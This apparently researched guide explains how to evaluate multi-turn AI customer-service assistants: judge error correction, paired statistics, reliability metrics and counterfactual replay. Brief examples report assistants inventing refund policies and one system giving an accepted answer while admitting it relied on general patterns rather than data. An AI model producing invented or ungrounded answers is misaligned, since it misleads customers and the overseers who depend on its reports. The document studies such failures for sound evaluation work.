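Suppose the shop's assistant promises free return postage in the third of its ten replies and asks the customer to pay for postage in the ninth. *SKG-Eval* (2026) calls this kind of contradiction a cross-turn failure. Both replies are polite and clear, so a judge that scores one reply at a time may give all ten full marks. Even if the judge gives the ninth reply 0 and the others 1, the average is 0.9, which looks like a good conversation.

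In one batch of 100 test conversations with the ordering assistant, a reviewer found 23 distinct faults, while the automatic release check passed every conversation. Many of the assistant's known problems involved several turns. In one test, the customer mentions a dairy allergy partway through and then confirms the order, so the assistant has to check the items already in the cart against the allergy.

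The judge had often described the faults. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. But it could score only how well the assistant understood the request, its brand voice and its personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The release check did not use these scores. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the release check, but they have not tested this. They also did not measure how many of the notes were false alarms, so a shop that failed every conversation with a note might block good releases.

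Per-turn scores work better when a single reply contains the whole fault. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), which covers mental-health conversations, average turn scores closely tracked whole-conversation scores. The two scores were also close for an AI interpreter, whose replies depend little on its earlier ones. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, one such system scored 94.3% on individual turns and 93.1% on whole conversations.

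People may find individual turns harder to label than outcomes. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, clinicians' agreement was 0.03 on individual turns and 0.64 on the final reply in the same conversations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The project withdrew its analysis of how replies got worse from turn to turn.

Scoring a conversation by its best turn, as Laban and colleagues did in the sharded experiments, gives credit to an assistant that reaches the right answer and then abandons it. When *DistressBench* credited any criterion that the model met at any turn, 13.5% more criteria counted as met, and the scores' agreement with the clinicians fell from 0.81 to 0.61. The clinicians were told to grade the final reply, so the drop doesn't prove that the final reply is the right thing to score. But a customer who is told £40 and then £45 has received a wrong answer,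 and the score should reflect that.

### End states and yes-or-no questions

Luo and Gao's scoring scheme for Meta's business assistants asks whether the assistant completed every valid request and, if not, what prevented it. Each conversation receives exactly one of seven end states, which might look like this in the shop:

| End state | Example |
|---|---|
| Full resolution | The assistant refunds £40 and answers a question about the box |
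| Partial resolution | It answers the question about the box and, as the policy requires, passes the refund to staff |
| Invalid conversation handled well | Someone sends advertising, and the assistant politely ends the exchange |
| Unfinished conversation handled well | The assistant asks for the delivery date, and the customer leaves |
| Model gap only | The assistant has the refund policy but promises £45 |
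| Business-information gap only | The customer asks about refunds to gift cards, the shop has no rule, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know |
| Both gaps | The shop has no rule on gift cards, and the assistant invents one |

The last three states show who can act on the failure. Better instructions or a better model may stop the assistant promising £45, but only the shop can decide its policy on gift cards. If 60 of 1,000 conversations have a model gap only, 30 have a business-information gap only and 20 have both, the model succeeded in 92% of conversations and the shop's information was sufficient in 95%. Luo and Gao count retrieval failures as model gaps, so fixing a model gap may require changing the harness.

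A single judge would have to settle many questions at once to choose among seven states. Luo and Gao instead use separate judges, each of which answers one yes-or-no question and gives its reasons. All of them take the business's facts from one store, so two judges can't score the same reply against different price lists. To find missing information, the system first lists the customer's requests and then checks each one. Software combines the answers by fixed rules. A shop could adapt the design as follows:

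1. If the conversation was spam, or the customer left before the assistant could finish, and the assistant behaved properly, record the matching "handled well" state and stop.
2. Record a model gap if the assistant did any of these: stated something false, contradicted an earlier reply, took a wrong action, skipped a required step, or asked again for a detail it already had.
3. Record a business-information gap if the shop's documents lacked a necessary fact or contradicted each other.
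4. If there is a gap, choose the state that matches the gaps found.
5. If there is no gap, record a full resolution if the assistant completed every request, and a partial resolution otherwise.

Changing any question or rule can alter the reported failure rate even if the conversations stay the same, so the shop should record which version produced each figure. It also needs to check the combined verdict against human labels. If each of the five questions about model gaps wrongly gets a "yes" in 3% of good conversations, and these errors are independent, the combined rule wrongly flags 14% of good conversations (1 − 0.97⁵).

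### What a judge's errors do to a failure rate

A judge that flags most failures may still be unable to tell them from clean runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs without changing the final reply, then gave a small judge only the request and that reply. The judge flagged 34 to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, although nothing in its input distinguished them from clean ones. When it received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself, and for three of the four invented promises it missed 41 of 42 cases.

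A judge's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of failures it flags, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of good conversations it flags. If the true failure rate is *p*, failures contribute TPR × p to the observed rate and good conversations contribute FPR × (1 − p). The observed rate *y* is therefore

y = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

The difference TPR − FPR is the *net detection rate*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. To recover the true rate, the tester rearranges the equation:

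p = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a judge has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, giving a net detection rate of 0.7. If the true failure rate rises from 5% to 8%, the observed rate rises from 13.5% (0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05) to 15.6% (0.10 + 0.7 × 0.08). Both observed rates are much too high because most of the flags are false alarms, and the observed rise is too small, at 2.1 points instead of 3.

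Correcting the rise restores its size but also magnifies the noise. With 1,000 conversations in each period, the standard error of the observed difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.135 × 0.865 / 1,000 + 0.156 × 0.844 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 points.

Dividing by 0.7 gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for the corrected rise of 3 points. The rise is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 conversations in each period, it would be about 4 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. With a perfect scorer, it would have been 2.7 standard errors using the original 1,000 conversations in each period.

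All of this assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the false-positive rate rose from 10% to 12.2%, the observed rate would rise from 13.5% to 15.6% with no change in the assistant. Luo and Gao therefore recommend remeasuring the net detection rate whenever the product, the traffic, the guidelines or the judge changes. The correction also needs some flags. The ordering assistant's release check reported no failures, so no calculation could recover the 23 faults from its result.

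### Reporting a corrected rate

The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from conversations that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reporting the corrected rate with an interval that covers both sources of error. If the judge has scored *n* conversations, and people have separately labelled *g* good ones and *b* failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

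[y(1 − y)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/g + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/b] / (TPR − FPR)².

The standard error is the square root of this variance. In the paper's simulations, where the judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, the recommended intervals, which include a small-sample adjustment, contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

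When failures are rare, the standard error can be nearly as large as the failure rate itself. With the judge from the example, a true failure rate of 5%, 1,000 scored conversations, and 200 labelled ones split evenly between good conversations and failures, the standard error is 4.4 points. Almost all of it comes from error in estimating the false-positive rate, because that rate applies to the 95% of conversations that are good. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels, which here means about 164 good conversations and 36 failures and lowers the standard error to 3.6 points.

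If people correctly labelled 200 randomly chosen conversations, the standard error would be 1.5 points. By Lee and colleagues' calculation, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both failures and successes improves on human labels alone, for the same number of labels, only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, even a judge that is right 95% of the time does not improve on them. Anthropic's advice to developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few graded by people is good for comparing versions, but not for estimating how often a rare failure happens.

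Comparing two versions is easier because the false-positive rate cancels out if it is the same for both. The net detection rate then only rescales the difference, so not knowing it exactly doesn't make a real change look like chance. The labelled set can also contain a larger share of failures than ordinary traffic, because Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

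### Meta's audits

Meta had used a panel of judges in production for over a year, alongside human reviewers, before anyone checked its verdicts on live conversations against independently audited labels. Measures of the individual judges had looked acceptable. On model gaps, the panel's net detection rate was −0.022, no better than chance. Luo and Gao report how it changed over later audits:

| Type of failure | First audit | Second | Third | Last reported | People, at the last audit |
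|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gaps | −0.022 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.550 | 0.611 |
| Business-information gaps | 0.299 | 0.45 | 0.518 | 0.686 | 0.553 |

A 10-point rise in the true rate of model gaps would have lowered the observed rate by 0.2 points at the first audit's accuracy and raised it by 5.5 points at the last audit's. The judges may have done better than people on business information because they systematically checked facts that software can read, but Luo and Gao don't claim that judges are better in general. They give no uncertainty intervals for their figures. The guidelines, judges, reviewer training and audit samples also changed between audits, so the audits can't show what caused the improvement.

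In a continuous series from one assistant, both people and judges improved for four and a half months, but over the next ten weeks most readings were flat, and the judges' reading on business information fell by 0.07. The reviewers' labels then matched the audit labels every time. Luo and Gao conclude that human accuracy had become impossible to measure, not that it was perfect.

They also compared judges and people with a combined process, in which a judge and a reviewer label each conversation independently. A stronger reviewer settles any disagreement after reading both labels and the judge's reasoning. In the table, precision is the share of tasks marked as completed that were completed, and recall is the share of completed tasks that the scorer marked as completed. The net detection rates can be calculated from the other three columns.

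| Assistant and scorer | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Net detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, judge | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
| A, people | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 0.38 |
| A, combined | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 0.62 |
| B, judge | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 0.46 |
| B, people | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 0.35 |
| B, combined | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% | 0.57 |

The combined process did best for both assistants, probably because judges and people make different mistakes. Luo and Gao say that it mainly improved on the judge's recall and on people's precision. That is true for assistant A, but for B it mainly improved on the judge's precision and on people's recall. They report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and the percentages for A would fit a sample of only 78 conversations, in which the combined process would have got five more right than the judge alone. The combined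 process also takes more of the best reviewers' time. A team with few reviewers can get some of the benefit by sending its best reviewers the conversations on which a judge and a first reviewer disagree.

### When a long history distorts the verdict

Earlier text can sway a model that judges a long conversation, just as it sways an assistant's reply. Huang and colleagues faced this problem when they compared replies written with the full history to replies written without the assistant's earlier messages. Their main judge, GPT-5, received the full history and rated the replies written without those messages somewhat lower in quality. As a control, they repeated the scoring with a judge that received only the user's turns and the two candidate replies. Under this setup, the replies written without the assistant's earlier messages often did about as well as the others.

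Some of the original preference may therefore have come from the earlier messages in the judge's context. But a judge without those messages can miss real faults, such as the assistant changing the wrong item when the user asks for changes to "the second one". One of the researchers scored 80 comparisons by hand and agreed with the main judge on quality in 92.5% of them, which suggests that any distortion was limited.

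The shop can use the control for questions such as "Did the last reply answer what the customer asked?" but not to check for contradictions or broken promises, which requires seeing the assistant's earlier replies. When both versions of the judge can answer a question, a person should read the conversations where their answers differ. The shop should also give the judge each conversation in a fresh context, so that earlier verdicts don't influence later ones.

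A judge that misses more failures in long conversations can make them look better than short ones when they are actually worse. Suppose it flags 80% of failures in short conversations but only 50% in long ones, with a false-positive rate of 10% in both. If the true failure rates are 10% for short conversations and 15% for long ones, the judge will flag 17% of the short ones and 16% of the long ones. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, and the same applies to conversations. To get enough failures in long ones, the shop can plant a contradiction in a correct conversation and have the judge score both versions, much as Mohammadi did. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so people should still label some real long conversations.

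## Choosing the number of runs and the figures to report

The tester has to summarize the conversation scores in a few figures and work out how much chance could have affected them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding assistants ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If a tester runs two versions once each and one scores two or three points higher, the difference could easily be luck.

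### What each figure is for

Five figures are useful for summarising repeated runs of one task. In the formulas, *n* is the number of runs, *c* is the number of successes, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, which is zero if *b* is larger than *a*.

| Figure | Formula for one task | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Sum of the scores / n | Which version to release, if all failures cost about the same |
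| Aptitude | 90th percentile of the scores | Whether the model can do the task at all |
| Unreliability | 90th percentile − 10th percentile | Whether to work on consistency or on ability |
| At-least-one-of-k success | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) | Whether to retry and keep a run that worked |
| All-of-k success | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | Whether to let the assistant act unsupervised |

The tester calculates each figure for every task separately, then averages over the tasks.

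Laban and colleagues show how aptitude and unreliability can distinguish two causes of the same fall in the mean. Suppose a model gets ten runs at each of ten instructions. When it receives them in full, it always succeeds on nine and always fails on the tenth, so it averages 90%. In conversation, its average drops to 60%. If it now always succeeds on six instructions and always fails on the other four, its aptitude has fallen from 90 to 60 and its unreliability is still zero. If it instead succeeds in six or seven runs out of ten on each of the original nine, its aptitude is still 90, but its unreliability has risen from 0 to 90. A developer might need a better model in the first case, but in the second the model can already follow the nine instructions, though not reliably.

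At-least-one-of-k success suits tasks where software can recognise a good result. One of the coding assistants that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. A programmer with automatic tests can run the assistant five times and keep a version that passes, but a customer asking about a refund can't tell which of five answers is right.

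This figure can also show what an improvement consists of. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), further training raised a Qwen model's mean success rate on business tasks but didn't significantly change how often it succeeded at least once in five runs. The training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do.

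### Percentiles on pass-or-fail tasks

Aptitude and unreliability work well for graded scores, such as the quality of a summary, but when every run scores 0 or 100, they can change sharply with one more failure. Linear interpolation, the usual way to calculate a percentile, takes a point between two neighbouring scores. With ten runs, the 10th percentile lies nine-tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest. If nine runs succeed, those two scores are 0 and 100, so the 10th percentile is 90 and unreliability is 10. If eight succeed, both scores are 0, so the 10th percentile is 0 and unreliability is 100.

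One more failure has raised unreliability by 90 points. A task with only two successes in ten also has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so neither figure shows whether the assistant usually completes a task or usually fails it. Averaging unreliability over many tasks smooths the jumps, but the average is then roughly the share of tasks with mixed outcomes. For pass-or-fail tasks, the success rate and all-of-k success are better figures to report.

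### Estimating all-of-k success

If eight of ten runs succeed, there are 210 ways to choose four of them, and 70 of those groups contain only successes. The estimated probability that four runs all succeed is therefore 70/210, or about 0.33.

Milletarì and Kundu explain that raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives estimates of all-of-4 success that are too high on average, because it counts groups in which the same run appears more than once. For a task with a true success rate of 80%, all-of-4 success is 0.8⁴ = 0.41, but estimates made this way from ten runs average 0.47.

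The recommended formula gives zero whenever there are fewer than *k* successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, reports the simpler estimate for that reason. A zero for one task does no harm in an average over many tasks, but the estimate for a single task is very rough when *k* is close to the number of runs. With ten runs and *k* = 8, the estimate is 1 after ten successes, 0.2 after nine and 0.02 after eight. A shop that wants to know how likely a particular request is to succeed in all of 8 runs should run it at least 20 times.

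A mean score doesn't determine all-of-k success, which also depends on how failures are spread over tasks. These three assistants all have a mean of 90%:

| Success rates on individual tasks | All-of-8 success |
|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

The tester must calculate the figure for each task before averaging, because raising the overall mean to the eighth power would give 43% for all three.

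The choice of figure can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once and Opus completed 17, but Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts and Gemini completed none. With only 25 tasks, the two-task gap in the first comparison is weak evidence of a real difference.

All these formulas assume runs of a task are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the shop's assistant refunds the kettle in one run and the harness doesn't reset the database, the next run is a different task. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also warn against multiplying the success rates of components that fail together. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of refunds, having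 a second copy check the work won't necessarily cut the rate to 1%, because copies of the same model tend to fail on the same cases.

### Comparing two contexts on the same cases

Suppose the shop runs 200 cases twice, once as a single message and once after ten turns about another order. The results are:

| | Passes with the history | Fails with the history |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without it | 148 | 22 |
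| Fails without it | 8 | 22 |

The assistant fails 44 cases with the history (22%) and 30 without it (15%), a difference of 7 points. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester gives each case a difference, *d*: 1 if it fails only with the history, −1 if it fails only without it, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these differences is 0.07. Its standard error, from the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends, is

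√[Σ(d − 0.07)² / (199 × 200)] ≈ 0.027.

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.7 to 12.3 points. The history almost certainly does some harm, but the amount is uncertain.

If the tester treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples, the standard error would be

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.039.

The interval would then run from −0.6 to 14.6 points, which includes zero, so the tester might wrongly conclude that there was no evidence of harm. The paired calculation is more precise because some cases are hard in either context, and those cases cancel out. It needs no extra conversations, only a record of which results belong to the same case.

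The eight cases that fail only without the history are also worth reading. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since the tester ran each version once, but in others the history may have supplied something useful. An average can hide many changes in both directions. The training that Milletarì and Kundu studied raised mean success on 104 banking-support tasks from 48% to 62%, yet the success rate fell on 28 of them.

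A shop that tests eight kinds of history separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has about a 34% chance of at least one false alarm if none of them is harmful. Holm's method limits the overall risk to 5%. It uses the p-value from each test, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the history had no effect. The tester sorts the eight p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first as significant if it is below 0.05/8, the second if it is below 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, applies this correction. For three or more versions of an assistant, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a single test of whether any of them differ. With only two versions, it is equivalent to the paired test.

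### How many cases and how many runs

The number of paired cases needed depends on the smallest difference that the shop wants to detect, δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop needs about

n = 7.85 × (variance of the differences) / δ².

7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 come from those two percentages. In the example, the two versions disagreed on 15% of cases, so the variance is about 0.15 − δ². Detecting a difference of 7 points takes about 230 cases, and a difference of 3 points takes about 1,300. With 200 cases, the shop had roughly a 74% chance of detecting the 7-point difference.

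Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference. The example contains an arithmetic error, and the correct figure is about 730. It also assumes no random variation between runs, so most conversation tests will need more questions than that. A shop should calculate its own number using the variance from a small trial.

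For a given number of conversations, more tasks are usually better than more runs of the same tasks. Miller divides the variance of a mean score into two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n.

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of runs of each. Extra runs reduce only the second part. Suppose the tasks range evenly from ones the assistant never completes to ones it always does. Here are three ways to use 400 conversations:

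| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.0 points |

One run per task can't show whether the assistant is consistent. A sensible compromise is to run a large set of cases once to compare average quality, and to run the few most important requests 20 times each to estimate all-of-k success, the chance that k runs of the same request all succeed.

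Repeated runs are also the right choice when the shop cares only about a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on their 500 coding tasks takes about nine complete runs of each version, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Smaller tests need more runs because their scores vary more. A set of 200 similar tasks would need about 22 runs to detect a 2-point improvement. The shop can't learn how a version handles other requests by rerunning the same tasks.

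Rare failures need a different calculation. If a test produces no failures at all, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which doesn't mean that the assistant never fails. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit, the shop needs about 3 divided by that limit in conversations without a failure. For the refund requirements, that means:

| Tolerated failure rate | Conversations needed with no failures |
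|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 20 | About 60 |

If one conversation fails, the first requirement needs about 4,700 conversations instead of 3,000. All these numbers assume that the scoring catches every failure.

### Turns and runs that are not independent

These calculations assume that cases are independent, but the turns of one conversation are not, because an assistant that misreads the delivery date in its second reply is likely to give wrong answers in later ones. Suppose a shop scores 200 conversations of ten turns each. If the turns in each conversation were either all right or all wrong, the 2,000 scores would contain only as much information as 200, and the correct interval would be about three times as wide as the one calculated from 2,000 independent scores.

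Runs of one task have the same problem. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3. On DROP, a real benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical published standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

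If every task has the same number of runs, the simplest solution is to average the runs of each task and calculate the standard error from the task averages. A more general method is to resample whole groups:

1. Put all the results that belong together into one group. For a test of repeated runs, a group is a task with all its runs in both contexts. For scores of individual turns, it is a whole conversation.
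2. Draw groups at random until there are as many as in the original test. The same group can come up more than once.
3. Calculate the figure of interest, such as the difference in failure rates or all-of-4 success, from the groups drawn.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The tester should group results at the highest level at which they are related. If the shop writes five versions of one conversation about a kettle, with different names and prices, all five belong in one group. The method tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than a few dozen groups. It also can't produce a failure that didn't occur in the test, so the table for rare failures still applies.

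### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help much

Setting the temperature to 0 looks like a cheap way to avoid all these repeated runs. Laban and colleagues tested this on 40 instructions, ten from each of the four tasks with right and wrong answers. They ran each instruction 20 times in every condition, and varied the temperature of the simulated user as well as the assistant's. The table shows the unreliability of the assistant:

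| Condition | GPT-4o at 1 | GPT-4o at 0 | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 17.8 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| Sharded, simulated user at 1 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Sharded, simulated user at 0 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 38.5 | 30.5 |

With the full instruction, GPT-4o became almost perfectly consistent at temperature 0. In conversation, with the simulated user's temperature at 1, lowering the model's temperature to 0 reduced unreliability by less than a quarter for GPT-4o and not at all for GPT-4o-mini. With both temperatures at 0, unreliability was still about 30. Because every task was pass-or-fail, this means roughly three instructions in ten had a real mixture of successes and failures.

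Small differences between runs still arise at temperature 0, as in the Feynman test, and they can affect whether a task succeeds. In a coding example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the "Let me search" run, the model looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the "Let me check" run, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

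Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. One of the coding assistants solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at 0. Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce variation between runs, because this can increase variation between questions. A model that picks the right answer 60% of the time at temperature 1 may always pick it at 0, and one that picks it 40% of the time may never pick it at 0. Testers should use the same temperature as the live application.

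### The 2026 agent-reliability metrics

Repeating the same request tests only one kind of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics in four groups, all on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests, each divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 |
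| Predictability | Match between stated confidence and success rate; higher confidence in successes than in failures; a combined measure, the Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken; 1 minus the average severity of violations |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. A task that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The Brier score here is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An assistant that is 90% confident of success on a task and fails scores 0.19 on it.

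The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 with known errors. They ran each task five times, then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated faults in a fifth of tool calls. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, much less than accuracy. Most models handled the tool faults well, but many did worse on reworded requests. Newer models were better at judging how often they would succeed, and broke fewer rules.

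Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. But the formula may explain part of the smaller models' consistency, since a task that always fails also scores 1. Outcome consistency therefore needs to be reported with the success rate. With only five runs, the metric also overstates consistency. A task that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

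A shop could extend the robustness metric to context by dividing the assistant's success rate with the history by its success rate without it. In the paired test, these rates were 78% and 85%, a ratio of 0.92. The paired difference is still the better basis for a decision because it comes with an interval and shows which cases changed.

### The case against one composite score

Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall score, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. An assistant that scores 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60 on these has the same overall score, 0.80, as one that scores 0.80 on all three. But the first assistant may fail when customers rephrase a request, which matters more in a chat application than in an automated process that always sends the same instruction. The researchers accept that different applications need different weights and advise developers to look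 at the individual metrics.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, go further and propose a profile with no overall score. The profile states what an assistant may do, where, how independently and under what controls, with supporting evidence and a date when the claim expires. The proposal also sets minimum standards, and an assistant that fails one for safety gets no profile, however good its average performance. It is a working draft for banks, but the same approach suits a shop. An assistant that wrongly refunds one late return in a hundred shouldn't pass because it answers product questions well.

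A composite is meant to help the shop choose between versions, since twelve figures rarely all favour the same one. The shop can choose without one by rejecting any version that breaks a limit in its written requirements, then comparing the rest on a single figure chosen before the test. For an assistant that issues refunds without supervision, that figure might be all-of-8 success on refund requests.

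The shop should publish the figure with its interval, the number of tasks and runs, and the exact versions of the model, system prompt, harness, simulated user and judge. Pan and colleagues stress that evidence from one configuration may not be valid for another. So if the shop changes its system prompt, it has to repeat the tests that the change could affect.

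## Finding what in the context caused a failure

A paired test can show that a history lowers the success rate without showing which part of the history is responsible. Reading the failed conversation is an unreliable way to find out. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that a label applied to a finished transcript can't separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. In one catalogue of failure types that the paper mentions, failing to verify work was also common in successful runs. A reader can also blame the wrong step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an assistant that issues a refund it should have refused. The step that issued the refund looks like the cause, but the assistant may have made the decision one step earlier.

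To establish a cause, the tester has to change something and run the conversation again. A workable order is:

1. Record the exact text the model received, with its settings and every tool result.
2. Replay the conversation unchanged several times to find out how often it fails.
3. Change one element, replay from the same point the same number of times, and compare the failure rates.
4. Do the same for each other suspect: the assistant's earlier replies, the user's messages, the retrieved text, the order of the material and its length.

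### Recording what the model received

Finding the cause requires a record of what the model received, which may differ from the conversation on the customer's screen because the harness or the provider may have cut or added text. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) save what a replay needs. For each call to a model, they save the messages in order, the tool descriptions, the model's settings, the required reply format and the reply. For each tool call, they save the arguments and the result. During a replay, the harness can then return the saved results instead of contacting live services, whose answers may have changed. In one of their replays that used a live service, Wikipedia rejected a request it had accepted the first time.

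Tools can also behave randomly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed by chance, and restored each state five times. The five copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed every difference. Replays can therefore agree with each other and still differ from the original run, so the tester should compare at least one with the original.

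Some mismatches between a replay and the original run don't matter. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, with no model involved. Only 42 runs matched the original in printed text, database changes and test results. The number rose to 68 when they reset the random-number generator before every step. In 25 of the 29 original mismatches, the first difference was in the expiry details of login tokens, and 24 of those 25 runs still ended with the right database. However, a live model might have reacted to the changed text.

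### Why the unchanged replay is essential

Suppose an assistant answers a refund question wrongly 10% of the time, by chance. A tester pulls 100 of the wrong answers from the logs, deletes a paragraph from the system prompt and reruns the conversations. About 90 of the answers will be right, so the paragraph will seem to have caused the errors even though it had no effect. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any set of conversations chosen because they failed.

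Many failed tasks succeed when retried. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested assistants that issued refunds and cancelled orders in the simulated back office of an online retailer. The researchers retried 124 failed tasks twice each, and only 78 failed again at least once. In a separate trial with the strongest assistant, only three failures recurred in this way. When they replayed those three unchanged, the assistant succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time.

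Canale and Soulis therefore measure the effect of an edit as

effect = success rate with the edit − success rate with the original action,

where both sets of replays start from the same step. The starting step matters because an assistant's chance of recovering varies during a run. In one late-delivery case, unchanged replays succeeded three times in five from step 42, once in five from step 43 and never from step 34. One diagnosing model suggested an edit at step 42, which never succeeded. Compared with the recorded failure, the edit seems to make no difference, but compared with the unchanged replay it seems to do harm. Five runs give only a rough estimate, though.

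Reruns can also fail in new ways. Luan and colleagues restarted 536 failed web tasks from the beginning, using systems in which several models work together. At temperature 0, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time, yet three attempts at each task fixed only 6.9% of the tasks. They also reran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. These tasks are much longer than a refund conversation, so the rates won't carry over to chat.

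Even a successful rerun may leave the fault in place. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The system never found the data, but in one rerun it gave the accepted answer, 30%, while saying that it was relying on general historical patterns.

If a conversation fails in only 1 of 20 unchanged replays, the failure may not have a single cause in the context. Detecting an improvement on a 5% failure rate would also take hundreds of replays, so the tester should usually move on to a conversation that fails more often.

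### Choosing the edit

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to edit a history, each of which answers a different question:

| Edit | Refund example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Change the assistant's "£45" to "£40" | Did this error cause the failure? |
| Move the same words to another role | Have the customer, not the assistant, state the £45 | Does it matter who seems to have said it? |
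| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the assistant's reply with filler | Does the content matter, or only the length? |
| Insert an error | Add the £45 to a conversation that went well | Is the error enough to cause a failure? |

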